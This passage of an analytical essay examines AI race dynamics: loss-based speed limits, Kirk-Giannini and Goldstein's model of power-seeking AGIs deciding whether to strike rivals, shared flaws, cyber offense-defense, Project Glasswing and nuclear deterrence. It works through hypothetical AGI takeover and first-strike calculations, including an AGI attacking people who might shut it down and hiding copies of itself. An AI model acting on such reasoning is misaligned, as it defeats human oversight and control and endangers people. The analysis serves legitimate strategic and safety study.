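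Companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. If one company's tokens are 20% longer, its loss per token will be about 20% higher even if its model predicts the same text equally well. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, but according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. So nobody could use the published figures to tell which company was ahead. Testing both companies' models on the same text would help, but the companies would have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data.

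Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but not the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Kaplan's figures, as given in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

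Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit that applied only to pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

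Such a limit would narrow a lead without removing it. Suppose a follower is seven months behind on the same path when the leader reaches the limit and slows to half speed. By the time the follower reaches the limit, the leader has made progress that would have taken three and a half months at the old pace. The gap in capability is half as large, but the lag is still seven months. The leader could also use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) mentions in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and pull ahead once the limit rose.

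Mistakes about the size of a lead matter even more between countries. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they used up the whole lead, the two sides would be level. If American companies slowed down by seven months, the average Chinese lag according to Epoch AI, but their true lead was only four months, China would end up three months ahead. American companies could make this mistake if a Chinese company kept its best model secret.

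Bauschard objects that a lead in AI is also not one quantity, since a country can be ahead in cyberattack but behind in cyberdefense. Kaplan proposes adding three measures that cover some of what loss misses: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is the most relevant to whether a lead would compound, but companies have good reason to keep it private. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that even OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Governments would have the same reason to keep military uses of AI secret, and commercial measures barely cover those uses.

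## Whether a leader can strike before the next AI can defend itself

A leader that can strike quickly may not give its rivals time for treaties, limits or threats of sabotage to work. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between power-seeking AGIs. The first one has a reason to disable every later one, since any of them might become strong enough to get in its way. A later system that foresees the attack has a reason to prepare for it.

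### Attack time, defense time and lag

Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from an AGI's creation until it is acting on its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defense.
- Lag is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables any rival without a defense.
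- Defense time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to set up a defense that stops such an attack.

In the simplest version there are two AIs, and both know which is ahead. The first always attacks and the second always defends. Suppose takeoff takes 100 days, the lag is 20 days, an attack takes 30 and a defense takes 8. The first AI can attack on day 130. The second starts on day 20, finishes its takeoff on day 120 and has its defense ready on day 128, two days before the attack. In general, the first AI wins if

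takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defense time

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

attack time < lag + defense time

If takeoff took only 10 days, the attack would come on day 40 and the defense would be ready on day 38, still two days early. So in this model a slower takeoff gives the follower no extra protection, which contradicts Bostrom's view that the length of the takeoff matters a great deal.

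The inequality favors the leader, because the follower survives only if the attack takes longer than the lag and the defense put together. If a defense takes longer to prepare than an attack, the leader wins even with a lag of almost zero. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before the follower has finished its takeoff, however fast the defense is. In one of the philosophers' illustrations, someone expects a lag of months and attacks and defenses that take days. This person gives a 90% chance that the lag is the longest of the three times and a 2% chance that the defense is. The leader wins in both cases, so its chance of winning is at least 92%.

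### When the times are uncertain

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give each one a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The follower's delay, which is lag plus defense time minus attack time, is then normally distributed too, and the leader's chance of winning is the chance that this delay is above zero. If the three times vary independently, the variance of the delay is the sum of their variances. The top two rows of the table are Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own cases, and the third applies their method to more evenly matched times. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

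| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Nearly 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | 0.3% |
| 20 (5) | 30 (5) | 8 (3) | 40% |

In the third case the average delay is 20 + 8 − 30 = −2 days, so on average the follower is ready in time. But the standard deviation of the delay is √(25 + 25 + 9), or about 7.7 days, so the leader still has a 40% chance of being able to strike before the follower is ready.

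Faster AI helps the leader unless the lag shrinks in proportion. If both AIs in the third case could attack and defend twice as fast while the lag stayed at 20 days, the leader's chance would rise from 40% to 94%. If the lag also halved, the chance would stay at 40%. Whether the lag shrinks in proportion also determines whether a leader's advantage in capability grows as research speeds up.

For the same reason, the two philosophers recommend limiting the resources that AGIs can use. If an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the follower lags by 51, the leader wins by one day. If scarce resources make attack and defense each take 50% longer and the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 days, and the follower is ready after 126. They also suggest that developers use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before release, which would give the follower a head start on its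 defense.

The philosophers tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defenses, mostly because of research on cybersecurity. If they are right, the leader can win at any lag. A seven-month lag, like the one that separated Chinese from American models, would be more than enough for an attack that took weeks.

### When an attack is worth the risk

An AI that could win might still prefer not to attack. In a later version of the model, the leader compares the expected value of attacking with the value of waiting. If p is its chance of success, it attacks when

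p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of waiting

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and waiting is worth 60. If a failed attack would leave it with 50, it needs a 20% chance of success to attack. If failure would leave it with 30, it needs 43%, and if failure would leave it with nothing, it needs 60%. A leader with a 40% chance would therefore attack only in the first case. If failing were no worse than waiting, it would attack with any chance of success.

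A leader whose strike fails could face retaliation or lose trade with the AI it attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. Ignoring the resources used to launch it, a first strike with a 90% chance of success makes sense if the gain from winning is more than a ninth of the loss from failing. With a 10% chance, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss. The paper argues that the risk of failure doesn't restrain the leader in a race to AGI, because a follower would be too thoroughly dominated to retaliate. But that argument assumes the leader's attack works, which is the point in dispute, and it is least convincing when the follower has nuclear weapons.

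The value of waiting matters as much. A leader that expects its rival to overtake it and attack later may value waiting at only 45. Then even the leader that would have 30 after a failed attack should attack if its chance of success is 40%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building AGIs that care much less about the distant future, so that total victory is worth little more to them than sharing power. If winning were worth 70 instead of 100, and waiting were worth 60, this leader would need a 75% chance of success to justify attacking.

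The follower's choice is easier. It would be destroyed if attacked without a defense, while preparing an unnecessary defense wastes relatively few resources. So it should prepare one if there is any reasonable chance of having it ready in time.

### An AI that does not know whether it leads

The philosophers next let either AI attack or defend. A follower's attack is unlikely to succeed, because it works against a defending leader only if the time needed to attack plus the follower's lag is less than the time needed to defend. The leader may also attack first, while the follower is undefended. An AI that isn't sure whether it leads has to consider this danger.

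For example, suppose the times are those in the third case above and the rival is equally likely to attack or defend. Winning is worth 100, surviving by defending 60, surviving a failed attack 30, and being destroyed 0.

| What the AI believes | Expected value of attacking | Expected value of defending |
|---|---|---|
| It leads | 79 | 60 |
| It follows | 15 | 48 |
| Either is equally likely | 47 | 54 |

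An AI that knows it leads should attack, but one that thinks the odds are even should defend. With these numbers, an AI should attack only if it is at least 63% sure that it leads.

For this reason, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AGIs uncertain about their rivals' capabilities. MAIM requires the opposite, since states have to see each other's projects to deter a bid for dominance. The proposals differ partly because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AGIs can't bargain, and information about a rival's strength prevents fights mainly by helping the two sides agree on terms.

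Uncertainty also preserves parity only if a defense has a fair chance of working. If the leader's attack always arrived before the follower's defense was ready, an AI with even odds of being the leader would have an expected payoff of 57.5 from attacking and 45 from defending. Two AIs in that position would both attack.

### Why more rivals make dominance harder

To dominate, a leader has to beat every rival that could stop it. If it has an independent 90% chance of beating each one, its chance of beating them all is about 59% with five rivals (0.9⁵) and 35% with ten (0.9¹⁰). A leader that needs at least a 43% chance of success before it will attack would attack five such rivals but not ten. With more rivals, its chance against each would probably fall as well, because it would have to divide its resources among more attacks. If it failed, more survivors would retaliate.

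This calculation treats all the rivals as equally hard to beat, although the closest ones matter most. In the third case, the leader has a 40% chance of beating a rival 20 days behind and a 99% chance of beating one 40 days behind. Adding ten rivals 40 days behind would therefore protect parity less than adding one 20 days behind. But lags also tend to be shorter in a crowded field, because more projects fill the gaps between the leader and the rest.

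### Shared flaws

Having many rivals to defeat limits the leader much less if their defenses can fail together. For example, if every rival runs software with the same flaw, one attack may disable them all. The next table keeps the leader's chance of defeating any single rival at 90%, but varies how often a shared flaw lets it defeat all of them at once.

| Rivals | No shared flaw | Shared flaw half the time | Rivals always fall together |
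|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 90% |

In the middle column the leader's chance never falls below 50%, however many rivals there are.

Today's models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, while random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across companies and designs. They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Shared weaknesses would also help an attacker,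 since a method that worked on one system would be more likely to work on all of them.

Programs written by AI have this problem too. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write the same missile-defense program in three languages, then ran the 48 usable versions on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 115. Many of the faulty versions, written by several companies' agents, contained the same geometrical error. But 27 of the 48 never failed, so an attack relying on that error would have failed against more than half of them. When three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller benefit from diversity in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). A majority vote among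 five programs from different models gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

Followers may make themselves more vulnerable by copying the leader. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models. They found that groups of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or a Claude Opus model could fall to fewer attacks than the models they started from. In a simpler experiment, they trained 20 image classifiers on labels from one teacher. Fooling 85% of the classifiers then took fewer different images, although attacks on individual classifiers worked about as well as before. Distillation can therefore shorten a follower's lag while making it easier for one attack to disable all the followers.

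Ordinary software spreads flaws in the same way. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) describes how programmers had reused one unsafe piece of code in the software that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and two open-source projects make for running AI models. The flaw let attackers run their own programs on the affected machines. Companies can also share a supplier. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that AI security incidents at those three companies involved the same testing vendor.

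These findings make the 35% figure for ten rivals look too low, but they don't show by how much. A wrong answer on a test is not a security hole, and an AGI preparing its defense would look for well-known flaws first. The same fix can also work for every AI that shares a flaw, so the first AI to find the flaw could warn the others. The leader may have the flaw too, which makes the flaw easier for the leader to find but also exposes the leader to the same attack.

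Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they'll fail independently, though choosing them carefully helps. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce their answers. Groups of five chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

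### Testing the model's assumptions

**Equal takeoff times.** Takeoff time cancels out only if both AIs take equally long. If the leader in the third case needs ten extra days, perhaps because its developers are more careful than the follower's, its chance of winning falls from 40% to 6%. If the follower needs ten extra days instead, the leader's chance rises to 85%.

In the model, an attack either disables a rival permanently or fails completely, and a finished defense works forever. A real AI might have copies in many data centers and recover from an attack that destroyed most of them. A leader whose attack failed might also try again, against a rival that now knew what to expect.

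Strength would then matter as well as timing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a formula from the economics of conflict in which the leader's chance of winning is C₁ᵐ/(C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ). C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower put into the conflict, and a higher m makes an advantage in computing power count for more. A leader with twice the follower's computing power has a 67% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 89% chance if m is 3.

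If the outcome of a strike depends on how strong each AI is, the shape of the takeoff matters too. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that is slow for nine months and very fast for the last three, with the leader six months ahead. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before the follower reaches the fast part. In the simple model this makes no difference, because a weak AI with a finished defense is as safe as a strong one. That seems implausible when the leader is far more capable.

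**The model assumes no theft.** It treats the lag as fixed, but a follower could shorten it by stealing the leader's AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions the view that spying could make any advantage short-lived. If theft cut the lag in the third case from 20 days to 5, the leader's chance would fall to about 1%. Theft would not help if attacks were quicker than defenses, since the leader then wins at any lag. A stolen copy would also have the original's flaws and probably its goals, so it might side with the leader against its new owners.

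The AIs in the model never bargain, because a follower that made concessions would have no guarantee against a later attack. If AIs could bind themselves to agreements, two of them might merge and end parity without a fight. Several followers might also pool their work on defense, which would help them all be ready before the leader could strike.

The model leaves out people, who might decide not to build such systems or might shut down the leader before it attacked. If people could intervene, the leader would have to finish its attack before its rival was ready and before anyone stopped it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats the encounter between an AGI and human authorities as a game with two stable outcomes, one in which neither side attacks and one in which both do. People who suspect the AGI of hostility have reason to shut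 it down first, and an AGI that expects this has more reason to attack. Even if people did shut down the leader in time, the next AI would become the leader.

### Whether many AIs would be safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AIs to one because some would probably share human values, provided that lasting wars among them are rare. Shared flaws could undermine this argument too. If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of sharing human values, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. If all ten are built with the same methods and turn out alike, the chance is only 10%, the same as with a single AI. More varied AIs would avoid this problem and be harder to defeat with one attack. But the philosophers point out that variety also makes it harder to align them all with one method, which might lower each AI's chance of sharing human values.

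## Whether advanced AI favors attackers or defenders

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs to attack faster than they can defend. Political scientists have argued for decades about when weapons favor attackers, and their theory helps show when such an advantage would threaten parity.

### Jervis's four worlds

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the best-known version of the theory in 1978. He thought that whether states content with what they have can feel secure without frightening each other depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Fixed forts, for example, are recognizably defensive because they can't be used to invade. Jervis combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

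| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell offensive arms from defensive ones | The most dangerous world. States can protect themselves only by threatening others, and may have to attack first. | Each state's arms still alarm the others, but all of them can be fairly secure. |
| States can tell them apart | States can arm without alarming each other and get warning of an attack, but aggression can still succeed. | The safest world. Peaceful states don't need offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away by buying them. |

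Jervis thought Europe before 1914 resembled the most dangerous world, largely because its leaders believed that attackers win. Machine guns and barbed wire in fact favored the defense, but Prussia's quick victories in the 1860s and 1870 had convinced the leaders otherwise, so in a crisis each wanted to mobilize first. Jervis concluded that these states would have lived in the safest world if they had better understood the weapons they already had.

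AI seems to belong in the top row. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that military and civilian uses of AI are closely integrated and often work identically. For example, a program that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing it and breaking into it. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, perhaps with watermarks or distinct hardware. This would move AI toward the bottom row, but a state planning a surprise attack would have a strong incentive to leave the marks off.

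It is hard to say whether AI favors attackers or defenders. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that AI is not inherently offensive or defensive, and that the same system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. They think attackers often have the easier task, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

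A greater offensive advantage may not always be worse for states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to deter attacks and any wars are large too. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but also shorter and less costly. However, quick, low-cost victories are also the most likely to end parity.

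### Can anyone measure the balance?

The main criticism of the theory is that nobody can measure the balance reliably. A common definition uses the ratio of spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1. But the outcome of a battle also depends on how well each side uses what it buys. German tanks led the breakthrough into France in 1940, but French tanks might have cut it off if they had been held together in reserve. French strategy was therefore part of the explanation, and the outcome alone doesn't show that tanks favor attackers.

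The political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that cyberattacks succeed largely because organizations manage their defenses poorly. Slayton estimated that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges probably cost the attackers more than the defense cost Iran.

Deaths in war aren't a good measure either. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance rarely changes, partly because deaths from conflict show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that if attacking became so easy that resistance was hopeless, states might surrender and fewer people would die.

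Defenders also adapt. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which let assassins shoot at a president from a distance. Predicting many more assassinations would have been a mistake, because the president's guards could change their methods too. But adapting takes time, and defenders will have less of it if AI makes new kinds of attack possible every few months.

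### How the balance changes as both sides invest

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that the balance can change when both sides increase their spending equally, which is another problem with treating it as a fixed ratio.

Suppose two equal armies face each other along a front with ten places where an attack could come. At most one unit of troops from each side can usefully fight at each place, and an attacker loses two units for every defending unit it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each army has one unit, the attacker sends all of it against a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, the attacker sends one unit to each of two places, and a total of 1.2 get through. With four each, the total falls to 0.8. With five each, nothing gets through, because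 the defender has half a unit at every place, which is enough to stop a full attacking unit.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Extra forces at first help the attacker exploit gaps in the defense, but eventually the defender fills them. The pattern occurs only if a fully defended place is nearly safe and the defender has enough resources to cover every place.

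Software can follow the same pattern. An attacker can exploit a flaw that it has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side has the same chance, s, of finding any one of them. The two sides search independently, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The chance that a particular flaw is left for the attacker is s(1 − s), so the chance that at least one is left is

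1 − (1 − s(1 − s))²⁰

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number left for the attacker | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 50% | 5 | Over 99% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

Better tools therefore help attackers first. A defender is no safer when both sides find 95% of its flaws than when both find 5%, and it becomes much safer only when it finds nearly all of them.

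The result depends on a few simplifications. If both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender, who fixes the flaws the attacker would have used. But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. A company whose AI writes a lot of new code has to find flaws faster than it creates them.

Parity also depends on what happens when one side has better tools. The follower can become fairly safe without catching up, but it may be very exposed before then. Suppose the leader can find 99% of the flaws in any program and the follower can find 50%. The leader is then almost certain to find a flaw in the follower's software that the follower has missed, while the follower has only about a 10% chance of finding one that the leader has missed in the leader's software. If the two later reach 99.9% and 99%, the leader's chance falls to about 18%.

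The danger also depends on what the attacker wants. One flaw may be enough to steal a model, whereas disabling a rival probably means breaking into many systems. If two equal rivals each have ten systems with separate flaws, and both sides find half the flaws, an attacker has about a 97% chance of getting into all ten of its rival's systems. If both find 95% of the flaws, the chance falls below 1%. The defender would lose that protection if its systems ran the same software, because one flaw could then give access to all of them.

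### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it first to organizations whose software many others rely on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a program called Project Glasswing.

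Anthropic gave about 50 partners access at first, then added about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and hoped to give defenders a permanent advantage.

The example with 20 flaws shows why giving defenders a head start could help. If defenders can already find 95% of the flaws while attackers still find only 5%, attackers have about a 5% chance of finding a flaw that hasn't been fixed. If attackers got the better tool first, they would almost certainly find one.

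Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

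The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws that became public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

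This combination is awkward for defenders because the clearest improvement was in the skill attackers need most. Defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, but they still have to repair it.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser. Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

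Anthropic concluded that security was now limited by how quickly people could check flaws, report them and write fixes, rather than by how quickly flaws could be found. The company expects AI to eventually make software much safer, but it sees new risks in the period when developers find flaws quickly and fix them slowly.

Later counts seemed to show the gap growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in Anthropic's public record in early September. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Between the two counts, Anthropic added nearly 800 findings for every fix it recorded.

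Defenders were faster than these numbers suggest. Most of the findings had not yet reached the maintainers, and a raw finding may be wrong. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the public record also leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

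Companies that own their code can fix it much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Many Glasswing partners also had Mythos Preview write fixes. But a fix protects a machine only once someone installs it, and power station operators may not want to interrupt operations for an update.

Slow repairs can cancel out most of the benefit of better searching. If both sides find 99% of the 20 flaws, the chance that the attacker can still use one is 18% when the defender has fixed every flaw it found, but 90% when the defender has fixed only nine-tenths of them.

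There was little sign that attackers were using the flaws Anthropic had found. Of 442 publicly cataloged flaws whose discovery was credited to the company, VulnCheck knew of two that attackers had exploited. This is weak reassurance, because victims don't always notice an attack, and attackers may not yet have had tools as good as the defenders'.

Glasswing may also have made parity between states less secure, at least for a while. Governments outside the program had to search their own software with weaker models, while an American company held the best tool for exploiting the flaws they missed. They did benefit from repairs to open-source software, which anyone could install.

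### Biology and autonomous weapons

One great advantage for defenders of software is that they can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. Defenses against disease spread much more slowly. In a table they call speculative, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, rate biology as strongly favoring offense and cyber as moderately favoring offense.

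Most of the delay in delivering the Covid vaccines came after the design stage. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. AI would mainly speed up the design, not the trials or manufacturing. Many people also refused the vaccine when it became available. Other defenses, such as watching for new diseases and screening orders for synthetic DNA, depend less on persuading the public, but governments have to set them up in advance.

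A biological weapon would be a poor way for one state to dominate another, because the disease could spread back to the attacker's own people. An AI system acting alone could not catch the disease, although it might still need people to run its power stations. Biological weapons therefore matter most to the balance between AI systems and humans.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI will bring military dominance quickly, partly because autonomous weapons depend on factories. The need for factories slows attackers as well as defenders, and rivals may notice the construction. China already makes most of the world's consumer drones, so an American lead in AI models might not become a lead in weapons.

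Larger numbers of weapons don't always end up helping the defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider missiles fired at a warship. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets past hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors score one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred score ten. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might come closer to forming a wall, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain.

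A strong defense in one field can't always make up for a weak one elsewhere. Nearly flawless software, for example, would not protect people from an engineered disease. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that an attacker needs to win in only one field if winning there is enough for a takeover.

### Laws and the attacker's dilemma

Otto and SammyDMartin also think laws put defenders at a disadvantage. An AI that wants to take over can break into other people's servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people. A company's defensive AI has to obey the law, which may give it few options outside its clients' networks. An AI working for the police could go further, but only within its own country and only after somebody had broken a law. If an army's AI acted abroad, it might start a war.

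This argument is strongest for an AI system acting alone against law-abiding companies. It matters less between states, since governments routinely authorize their spies to break foreign laws. Obeying the law also helps defenders get money, staff and help from the authorities. They would probably start with far more computing power than an AI that had to steal it.

Naci Cankaya, who works on ways to verify how people use AI hardware, disputes the wider assumption that attackers usually have the advantage. People often say that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Cankaya replies that an attacker also has to stay hidden throughout an attack, because the defender needs to notice it only once. If an attack has 20 steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each one, the attacker has only a 12% chance of finishing undetected.

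Detection deters attackers only if they lose something when caught. As with a risky first strike, attacking is worthwhile only if the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. If a successful attack gains the attacker 10 and being caught loses them 40, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to make attacking not worthwhile. Cankaya argues that several independent powers can coexist without a ruler above them if attacking is usually against their own interest. Larger attacks are easier to notice, and defenders can make attackers more cautious by keeping their detection methods secret.

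Cankaya's argument is weaker when a successful attack would bring permanent dominance. If success is worth 1,000 instead of 10, attacking is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is above 96%. Punishment also requires that the victim survive and that the attacker can be reached. A superintelligence with hidden copies of itself might have little to fear even if everyone knew what it had done. The argument is therefore more convincing for spying, theft and limited sabotage than for an attack that could end all resistance at once.

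### When a first strike becomes tempting

Jervis distinguished whether a dollar spent on attack beats a dollar spent on defense from whether it is better to strike first or wait. The answers can differ. For example, two rivals might each protect their networks cheaply and well but keep all their most capable AI in a few data centers. Whoever struck those data centers first would win, even though defense was generally easier. Keeping copies of the AI in many places would remove much of the temptation to strike first, while mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would preserve some of it by design.

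Secret flaws give an attacker another reason to hurry, because they stop being useful once the defender finds them. If each side independently finds half of 20 flaws, the attacker has, on average, five that the defender has missed. If the defender's share then rises to 95%, that average falls to half a flaw. An attacker that sees better defenses coming may therefore use the flaws it knows about while it still can. So a program that will eventually make everyone safer could increase the risk of an attack while the program is under way.

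Mistaken fear can have the same effect. Miles Brundage warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state may feel forced to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent. Leaders in 1914 similarly overestimated offense, and with AI governments have even less information, since they can't count a rival's secret flaws the way they count its tanks.

Parity is most likely to persist if followers can repair their systems almost as fast as anyone finds flaws in them, recover from the attacks that succeed, and identify the attacker. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, defense time includes repair time, so an AI that finds its flaws quickly but waits weeks for people to fix them is slow to defend itself. In late 2026, large companies that controlled their own code were closest to meeting these conditions. The volunteers who maintain much of the software everyone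 shares were much further from meeting them, and their code also runs in the large companies' products.

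## Whether an AI lead can overcome nuclear retaliation

A state that loses control of its computer networks may still have nuclear missiles on submarines. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that for this reason AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another. If he is right, a nuclear power could fall far behind in AI and still be safe from invasion.

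### How a weak state deters a strong one

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war mainly because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of America's. Before 1945, a state that small would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. Now the United States can't safely invade North Korea, despite having thousands more warheads, and American pressure hasn't stopped the North Korean weapons program.

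Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units of value in a nuclear war. A side that gains V units by getting its way should accept a risk of war of up to V/(V + 1,000). If conquering the follower is worth 20 to the leader, and survival is worth 100 to the follower, the leader will accept a risk of about 2% and the follower about 9%, so the leader backs down. If they quarrel over an island worth 10 to the leader and 4 to the follower, the limits are about 1% and 0.4%, so the follower backs down. These limits don't depend on the size of either side's army or economy.

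The leader would accept more risk if a war did it less damage. If it could reduce its own loss from 1,000 to 100, it would accept a 17% risk to conquer the follower, which is more than the follower would accept to survive.

### What AI would have to achieve

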